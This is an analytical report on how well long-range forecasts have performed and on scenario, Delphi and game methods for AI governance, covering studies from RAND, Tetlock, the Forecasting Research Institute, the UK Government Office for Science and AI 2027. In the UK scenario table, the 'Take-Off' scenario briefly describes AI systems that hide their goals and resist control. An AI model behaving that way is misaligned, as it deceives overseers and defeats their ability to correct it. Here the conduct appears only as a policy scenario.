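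Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two US Army researchers, reported a similar split in 2018 after checking forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts had been fairly accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information had done better than those about weapons and other physical equipment. Japan's government has used Delphi to survey large numbers of scientists about every five years since 1971. Its science policy institute later judged that most of the developments in the early surveys had come about at least in part. Many had come about only in part, so the success rate depends heavily on whether partial successes are counted.

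Energy forecasters did much worse than any of these. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) describes a study by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey of long-term forecasts for the United States. In 1972 the Department of the Interior assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year and forecast 201 exajoules for 2000. The actual figure was 105, which implies growth of only about 1.2 per cent a year. Dozens of other forecasts from the 1970s varied widely, but almost all were too high, so their spread was a poor guide to the real uncertainty, as RAND had already found with its Delphi groups' answers. Forecasters had expected energy use to keep rising in step with the economy, but after the 1973 oil embargo high prices led firms and households to use energy more efficiently.

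### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, an American funder of research on AI risks, wanted to know how far the organisation could trust forecasts of ten years or more, so he commissioned a large study from the consultants Bryce Space and Technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including RAND's 1964 Delphi, *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*, and could verify 435 of them. Forecasts based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate.

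Mullins also found that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year forecasts. Her scoring rule probably explains much of this, because it allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast period in either direction. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, but a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 could be almost ten years out and count as a success.

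Muehlhauser concluded that such studies could teach him very little, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define how accurate they had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's team found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

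Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that person was well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 95. We usually can't tell how hard the questions were either, because nobody at the time put them to ordinary educated people or recorded what a simple trend line would have predicted. The forecasters had little reason to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser's remaining reasons are that few studies can show why one method did better than another, and that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones a funder needs today.

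Most of these problems come up in a dispute over the records of individual futurists. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that their record looked "fine", citing a study he had commissioned of three science fiction writers. It found that nearly half of the clear predictions by Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke had come true, and about a quarter of Robert Heinlein's. The programmer Dan Luu replied that the record was bad. He assessed the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia and judged that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had been right 7 per cent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent.

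Kurzweil and Luu scored different people by different standards. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and gave himself 86 per cent. Luu's most successful forecaster, the economist Bryan Caplan, was right every time, mainly because he bet against other people's rash predictions. Scoring by percentage correct rewards that kind of caution and penalises anyone who tries harder questions. More usefully, Luu observed that the futurists who did badly applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they hardly knew, while those who did well knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes. He admits that he picked the successful ones from memory, so this observation is plausible but untested.

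Karnofsky seems right that the record does not show that long-range forecasting is hopeless. But a funder making decisions about AI needs to know whether today's forecasters are well calibrated, and can't learn that from the fact that nearly half of Clarke's predictions came true.

Statisticians can sometimes make forecasts well calibrated by giving wider ranges. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested six simple models on ten economic variables across several countries. For variables that tend to drift, the best guess was the latest value, with a range that grows with the square root of time. This model, called a random walk, gives a range five times as wide at 25 years as at one year, and its ranges were reasonably well calibrated even at 25 years. The Department of the Interior's 1972 energy forecast would have been much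 better with a range that widened in this way, although planners might have found it too wide to use.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock's study is the best test so far of probability forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Some participants specialised in these subjects, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

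A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), lists the average 25-year forecasts. These are some of them:

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared and tested a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes, 1998 |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes, 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes, 1998 |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
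| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The specialists gave higher probabilities than the generalists did to all three countries that tested, and lower ones to most of the others. Their average Brier score over all periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists. The specialists gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not 98 per cent of the time in five-year forecasts and 97 per cent in 25-year forecasts. For the generalists, the figure fell from 93 to 89 per cent.

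The specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders, and both groups' performance dropped from 86 to 75 per cent as the period lengthened. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that nuclear programmes follow a more regular pattern than border changes. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many local reasons, and someone who knows Sudan well may know nothing about Ukraine.

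Tetlock and his co-workers are rightly modest about these results. They chose questions about things that change slowly, on which forecasters had a fair chance, and put them to very few people. Only four of the 1988 group were nuclear specialists. Participants also had to answer quickly, in about a minute per country. Still, the results contradict the strong claim that nobody can forecast world politics decades ahead.

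The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. If a risk is f in each period and does not change, the chance of at least one event over T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

The specialists on average put the risk at 11 per cent over 25 years. That compounds to 37 per cent over a century, close to the 40 per cent they gave. The generalists put the 25-year risk at 18 per cent, which compounds to about 55 per cent over a century, but they gave 42 per cent. People often fail to raise their estimates enough as the period lengthens, which matters for anyone who regulates a technology with a small yearly chance of disaster.

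The specialists scored better than the generalists because they were less worried about nuclear war and none happened before 2022, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a different rule for catastrophes, the logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event with forecast probability f happens. If a disaster follows forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, a much larger penalty for the forecaster who gave the lower probability.

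### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people to forecast the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments on short-term questions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts for those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

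Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probabilities that they had assigned to what then happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Their actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their actual score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
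| Their actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better, but they still gave the Olympiad result less than a one in eleven chance. The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so they are not independent evidence. Someone who failed to foresee that improvement would miss all four.

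The forecasters were too hopeful about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Together with Albright's results, these errors suggest that people overestimate progress in technologies that need large plants and underestimate it in software. Solar panels are an important exception, since official forecasts underestimated their growth for years. Factories make them in huge numbers, so each improvement spreads quickly.

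Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which favour such rules.

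Participants who were more accurate on short-term questions were no more and no less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than the others, so short-term accuracy did not show whose views on the distant future deserve more trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The superforecasters' good record on short-term questions is therefore no basis for trusting their low estimates of the danger from AI, and the specialists' better results on AI progress do not prove their higher estimates right.

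### When experts expect general AI

RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), shows how far the typical forecast dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have moved. AGI means roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

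| Forecasters | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, on machines that beat people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers, on full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, on an easier test of general AI | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra's model based on computing power | About 2050 (2020) | About 2040 (2022) |

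In 2016, researchers were first asked when AI would be able to do every task, and their median answer was 2061, 45 years away. The median had hardly changed by 2022, when it was 2060, or 38 years away. In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, it dropped to 2047, or 24 years away. Past forecasters have often placed general AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, so the latest median might only reflect the same habit. But researchers now have much more evidence of progress than their predecessors had, and a few forecasts have moved later instead of earlier. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario AI 2027, had moved his own estimate later, to about 2030.

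Sarma and colleagues regard the shift as a real signal because surveys, crowds and models all point in the same direction. But the people behind these methods watch the same new systems and read one another's forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared networks can produce shared errors.

Definitions can change a forecast date more than any evidence does. In 2023 the same survey gave 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116, 69 years later, for machines that could do every job. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues at one point attribute the later date to the time it takes to put technology to use, but the survey's instructions limited both questions to what would be feasible. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. A minister who quoted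 only one of the dates would misrepresent what researchers believe.

The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects society. An engineer who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, so the delay for AI could be shorter, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

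Experts also disagree widely about particular achievements. In a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had solved only one of them. Unlike most forecasts of general AI, this one has a clear test. If AI solves one of the problems in time, a forecast of 81 per cent will get a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent will get 0.49, where lower is better. If it does not, the scores will be 0.66 and 0.09.

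### Forecasts as a reason to look again

General AI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of forecasting it correctly. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to use the forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around one date. Defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they could prepare for early general AI the same way.

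They also recommend triggers for reassessment, observable events that would show an assumption no longer holds. Examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI doing more than half of AI research. The right trigger depends on the policy. Rules about dangerous capabilities have to take effect when a capability first exists, perhaps inside a company, while retraining schemes can wait for changes in employment, provided someone has already prepared them.

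Sarma and colleagues do not want these triggers to set off policies automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, without much change in policy. People also disagree about what each milestone means, such as whether an AI system is working "on its own" if an engineer checks its work once a day. These are good reasons against a fully automatic rule, but the same history suggests that a trigger with no obligation attached will be ignored. A reasonable compromise would be to require a public review within a fixed time, so that officials keep their discretion but must explain any decision not to act.

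### Can AI do the forecasting?

In a tournament that ran from July to October 2023, the language model GPT-4 did no better than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of evidence up to May 2026, reports that AI systems now forecast better than the general public and about as well as active Metaculus users. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one AI system finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but this was only a middling result among the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

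The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI in 2025. In Metaculus contests held over four successive quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems every time. On ForecastBench, superforecasters also did better, with an average Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 against 0.101 for the leading model. If the trend continued, AI would catch up in about November 2026 on ForecastBench and June 2027 on Metaculus. The first date has passed, and models have improved a great deal since the last team contest, so AI may already match the best human forecasters on short-range questions.

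Several groups have claimed that it reached that level earlier, but they mostly tested models on questions whose answers were already known. The answer may be in a model's training data or turn up in a search, and instructing the model to disregard it doesn't work well. For the same reason, researchers can't build a reliable long-range record by asking a 2026 model to forecast the year 2000 from 1975, unless they train it only on text written before 1975.

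### Forecasts of laws and treaties

Much less is known about forecasts of institutions. Mullins sorted her forecasts into technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources, with no category for law or politics. Tetlock's work comes closest to covering these subjects. In his earlier studies, specialists forecasting changes of leader and policy up to five years ahead had trouble beating simple base rates. The 25-year results on nuclear weapons are more encouraging, and they are relevant to a treaty because most of the countries on the list had promised not to build a bomb. But the participants forecast what each country would do, and nobody asked them whether the treaty would hold or what difference it made.

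Institutional change can also make the questions out of date. The 1988 list of possible nuclear powers left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which were then part of the Soviet Union. Three years later both were independent states with Soviet warheads on their soil, an outcome that even perfectly calibrated answers to every question on the list would not have covered.

In his comments on Tetlock's study, the political scientist Paul Poast argues that a government gains little from hearing that Iran has a 30 per cent chance of going nuclear. It wants to know how that figure would change if it eased sanctions or threatened an attack. Sarma and colleagues similarly ask for forecasts of AI that depend on which policy a government adopts. Such forecasts are more useful but harder to check, because only one of the policies will be tried and the forecasts for the others can't be tested. Forecasters can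 still build up a record by making many conditional forecasts and scoring only those whose conditions are met. Treaties are few and last for decades, so a record of forecasts about them will take a very long time to build.

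## Scenarios, expert panels and games about governing AI, 2021 to 2026

Governments are writing rules for AI long before anyone has a track record in forecasting AI treaties. To work out what those rules may have to withstand, officials and researchers have used older methods from futures studies. Between 2021 and 2026, the British government produced two sets of AI scenarios, the American researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or led two detailed stories about AI, several organisations questioned panels of experts, and a group of researchers ran a role-playing game.

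### From 32 futures to five

A team that crosses two uncertainties gets four scenarios and leaves out its other uncertainties. Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, starts from a longer list of uncertainties. Analysts write down the possible outcomes of each one, compare the outcomes in pairs, and discard every combination that contains two outcomes that cannot occur together.

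The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office, which advises British ministers, used this method in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. The office chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and whether countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

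If the experts had decided that weak AI could not be in use everywhere and that AI open to everyone could not be safe, they would have discarded 14 of the 32 combinations and kept 18. Each of these two pairs occurs in 8 combinations, and 2 combinations contain both. The office's actual checks left 13 combinations. The experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

Comparing pairs saves much work when the list is long. Six factors with five outcomes each produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. But one wrong judgement about a pair can remove a quarter of all the futures, as either of the two invented rules would have done. The office generally assumes, for instance, that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it concedes that high costs, the law or public distrust could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces.

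### The 2026 update

The office published a new set of scenarios in June 2026 because AI had changed so much since 2023. It cites METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems by measuring, among other things, how long a software task takes people to do. The longest tasks that leading models could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office kept its five uncertainties but treated job losses separately from AI adoption, which made six. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the set.

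| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Safety | Jobs | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Defences contain most harm | Losses in certain roles and sectors | China gains on the United States |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Widespread malicious use | Considerable losses | Many companies and countries compete |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most mental tasks | Mostly secure, under shared standards | Some losses, many new roles | Allies cooperate, but cannot easily check compliance |
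| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Generally safe | Large losses among office workers | Britain depends more on the United States |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all mental tasks | AI systems hide their goals and resist control | Widespread losses | The United States leads an arms race with China |

The Government Office for Science gave the scenarios no probabilities. Health and defence departments can therefore use the same five scenarios without first agreeing on how likely each one is, and officials have less excuse to ignore Take-Off. But a department with a fixed budget gets little help in deciding which scenario to prepare for first. In its general findings, the office does expect a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the scenarios in which they do.

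It also left out any response by the British government, so that departments could test their own policies. For example, a department could test a plan to retrain 50,000 office workers to check the output of AI systems. Few of them would need the retraining in Slow Burn. The plan might work well in Augmented Growth, but it would be far too small in Transformation Economy, because companies would no longer want people to check most of the work. If the scenario already included a retraining scheme, officials could not see what theirs added.

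Because of this choice, the scenarios leave out how governments respond when voters are angry. The office acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to heavy government intervention, which the office had ruled out of scope. The assumption is also hard to maintain in Augmented Growth, where allied countries, presumably including Britain, agree on safety standards. Climate researchers had trouble with a similar choice, because many readers mistook a future without new climate policy for the expected one.

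The office says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This demand shows that officials find the scenarios convenient, but not that any policy improved. The office now wants the new set to be a shared baseline for the whole government. That would stop the finance and education ministries from planning for incompatible futures, but any gap in the set would then affect every department. One such gap is that the most powerful AI appears only in a scenario with poor safety and little cooperation. A diplomat who wants to know how an international agreement would cope with AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything will have to write that scenario separately.

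The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has also produced five scenarios for advanced AI. Its method draws two lessons from scenarios in other fields. Shell's energy scenarios suggest that supply bottlenecks and geopolitics can speed up or stop a technology's development, which matters for AI because it needs large amounts of chips and electricity. The social pathways used in climate research are a reminder that AI will arrive in societies with very different levels of inequality and government capacity. The centre contrasts these sets of scenarios with a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo, which follows one path and deals only with AI.

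### What 2026 looked like from 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could think of, then continued it plausibly year by year to 2026. Interviewed for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said that reality had stayed closer to the story than even he expected.

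He foresaw that companies would spend more than $100 million training a model and that huge numbers of people would use chatbots. He also expected that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer, in organised groups, before answering. He dated the conflict over chip sales to China to 2024, which was two years too late. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse.

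Kokotajlo's largest error was predicting that AI-written propaganda would push Western liberals and conservatives on to separate internets, each with its own technology. Some people did move to new social networks for political reasons, but AI was not the main cause and the split was far smaller than he predicted. He now suspects that he extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies seemed to lean left. Several of them later moved towards neutrality or supported Donald Trump.

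*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the essay's predictions for the years up to 2024. Its yearly results add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, few people in 2021 expected anything like what followed, and such a list would have been a good guide for a regulator who took its technical predictions seriously.

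### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) continued the story. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research. Within about a year, its AI goes from writing all the company's code to surpassing people at everything. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's two endings are human extinction and a permanent concentration of power, and its millions of readers included the US vice-president, J. D. Vance.

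The team filled the story with figures and dates so that people could check it. It marked its own work in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These are some of the results:

| Claim in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025, AI scores 85% on a standard test of repairing software | 74.5% |
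| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | It took until October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About four months, on one measure |
| In mid-2026, China's government brings its AI companies' work together | No sign of it by August |

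In February the team estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed in the story. It then calculated new dates by dividing the story's timings by 0.65. The story's crucial year, 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. The same events would therefore begin after 21/0.65 = 32 months and end after 33/0.65 = 51 months, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

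The 65 per cent figure depends on how one averages very different predictions. The team averaged several categories, while averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected test scores and data centres. Progress on the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was only 17 per cent of what the story had predicted. The objection was strong at the time, because that speed-up drives the whole plot.

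Nine months later the evidence on that point had reversed. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. This is one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, but it concerns what critics had found lacking.

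The team's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November all the team's forecasters said that AI able to replace the company's researchers as well, a harder task, would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their computer model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The team deserves credit for publishing this so prominently, but a model that gave such a low probability to what happened by November is a weak basis for confidence about the following year.

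They also changed what they were forecasting. Since August, they have given the dates they would expect if companies went as fast as the technology permits and no government slowed them down. This makes sense if the purpose is to tell governments how long they have to act, but if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

### For and against a single path

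Kokotajlo admits that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few separate predictions. He values it because writing out each step can show that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or reveal a plot hole. It also raises questions that nobody had thought to ask. While writing about 2026, he had to decide what chatbots would say when asked whether they had feelings, a question that estimating the probability of "AGI by 2030" would never have raised. Companies later had to decide this too, and some of them gave quite different answers.

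A detailed story is also easier to criticise and to check against events than a vague one. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the estimates behind AI 2027, expected longer timelines because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Its forecasters found the story far-fetched in 2025, but a year later thought many of its details were uncomfortably close to events.

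The first objection to the scenario concerns its title. In November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median estimates were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50 per cent only in 2029, and there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027. Millions of readers saw the title, and far fewer will have read the note. Experiments on forecasters have also shown that vivid detail makes a story seem more probable than it is. Including a second ending does little to correct this, because both endings follow the same first two and a half years of events.

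For governance, a more serious weakness is that both stories did worse on politics than on technology. Kokotajlo was roughly right about what models could do and when, but wrong about separate internets and, so far, about China's government taking charge of its AI companies. In its August review, the team said its largest error was about how much the public cared about AI. Technical progress followed trends that Kokotajlo could extend, such as spending on training, but he had no similar trend for predicting when a government would step in. A minister could reasonably use these stories to consider what AI systems might soon do, but should trust them much less on how other governments will react.

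In July 2026 the AI Futures Project turned from forecasting to planning with *AI 2040*, which describes what the team thinks should happen. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They hold it back until 2040 and use the decade to make it safe. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. One reader replied that the plan assumes politicians will come to see AI as its writers do by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. This is a good criticism, because a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty might well nationalise the companies instead.

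### Three panels of experts

In their 2024 policy Delphi on European AI rules, Ojanen and colleagues found that about 86 per cent of the specialists on the panel wanted strong treaties or international bodies for global governance by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought them likely. About 81 per cent expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, and none of them welcomed this. In the second round, 80 per cent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

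The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, so one person's answer changes a result by about five percentage points. Only three of the responses across both rounds came from industry, so the panel's rejection of self-regulation is weak evidence of what companies would accept. The exercise also lacked the main feature of a Delphi, because the organisers gave the panel only general findings from the first round and then asked new questions. Seven of the 19 people in the second round had not taken part in the first. The results therefore show what the specialists thought, but not whether an opponent's argument could have changed their minds.

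Theodore Gordon and Jerome Glenn founded the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, in the 1990s. Gordon had run one of the first Delphi studies with Helmer at RAND in 1964, and he later helped to develop the real-time Delphi, in which participants see the group's current answers online and can revise their own at any time. For its study of general AI, the project first put 22 questions to 55 specialists from the United States, China, Russia and several other countries. It turned their answers into a list of possible rules for developers, governments and the United Nations, along with five models of global governance. A much larger group then rated the rules and models in a real-time Delphi. One model was a UN agency for AI, and another would place the most powerful chips in a few computing centres under international supervision, with equal access for every country that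 joined the treaty.

The Millennium Project's study is more useful as a catalogue of proposals than as a forecast, because its participants considered what governing general AI would require, not what governments would agree to. They could call many rules important without having to choose among them. Giving each participant a limited number of points to divide among the rules would have made them set priorities, as treaty negotiators must when time and goodwill are limited. The work did reach diplomats through Glenn, who in 2025 chaired a panel for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel proposed a global observatory for general AI, a certification system and a framework convention.

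The largest of the three groups answered a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, collected between April and June 2026, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*; 237 of them covered every section. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales. The first was how many organisations would be able to build the most advanced AI, from two or three to dozens. The second was how AI would be governed, from common rules with enforcement to a separate, competing system in each major country.

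More than 80 per cent expected governance to be closer to the fragmented end. They split on the number of builders, with 54 per cent expecting many and 46 per cent expecting few, and only a tenth chose anything near the middle. An average would have been especially misleading here because it would have described a world that hardly anyone expected.

The split also depended on age. Of respondents aged 65 or over, 32 per cent expected only a few builders, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. Leaving out the oldest group reverses the overall result, because about 57 per cent of the other two groups expected only a few builders. Older respondents may remember more technologies that began with a few companies and then spread, or younger ones may know more about the cost of training a model. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

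The low expectations for governance are partly due to the scale. The top score would require every major country to follow the same rules and submit to enforcement, which is more than most existing treaties achieve. A world with a modest agreement on testing, regular meetings and no penalties could still score 30, and would be very different from one with no agreement.

Some of the published conclusions go beyond what the survey questions support. CFR wrote in its summary that more than 70 per cent of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. But in the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents said how far each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. Someone who thinks an accident would bring countries together may still think an accident is unlikely. More than 70 per cent also said that a binding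 treaty would make governance more coherent, which is almost true by definition.

Respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China as the way to bring about such a treaty, ahead of the European Union or the United Nations. The panel in Europe also had little faith in the UN, rating it well below standards bodies and smaller international agreements as a forum for cooperation on AI. If both groups are right, most countries will have little part in writing the rules they must follow.

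### Playing the race

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, participants have to deal with each other's decisions, unlike people answering a survey. Teams play the leading AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Each turn, they choose which research to fund, using a chart that shows which advances must come before others. They also make policy, bargain with other teams and respond to crises. Facilitators work out the consequences, and the game moves towards AI powerful enough to transform society.

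*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilise the game's world, and avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation between rivals. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered more than many players expected, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

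A government that plans to win a lead and use the extra time for safety research may be assuming that its rivals cannot steal the technology. A player who loses a lead to theft in the game will probably remember that risk better than someone who reads about it in a report. The game's designers offer it mainly as training, and the experience is valuable for that purpose.

The games are much weaker as evidence about the real world. The designers decided how quickly AI could advance and how dangerous it would become, so when players raced into disaster, the outcome partly reflected those choices. The lessons also come from the facilitators' impressions, and a volunteer playing a president does not have to win an election. Kokotajlo and colleagues used war games in preparing AI 2027, so if the scenario and the games both end badly, that may reflect shared assumptions.

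Researchers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could randomly assign players to twenty games in which inspectors can detect secret training and twenty in which they cannot, then count how many agreements survive in each group. The result would still be about a game, but it would show whether inspection matters to people who have an incentive to cheat.

### Short horizons and familiar faces

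| Exercise | Years it looks ahead | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, 2026 | 4, with brief notes on 2040 | Officials and experts from universities and industry |
| AI 2027 | Mainly 3 | Five writers, with comments from other experts |
| European policy Delphi | Mostly 6 to 10 | 29 specialists in AI policy |
| CFR survey | 9 | 362 people, mostly in North America |
| AI 2040 | 14 | The AI Futures Project |

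Most of this work stops between 2030 and 2035, for good reasons. The British office chose 2030 so that its scenarios would stay relevant while AI changed quickly. In its notes on 2040, it warns that outcomes become much more uncertain. If AI 2027 is right, a detailed account of the institutions of 2050 would be pointless, because AI systems would be making or advising on most decisions long before then.

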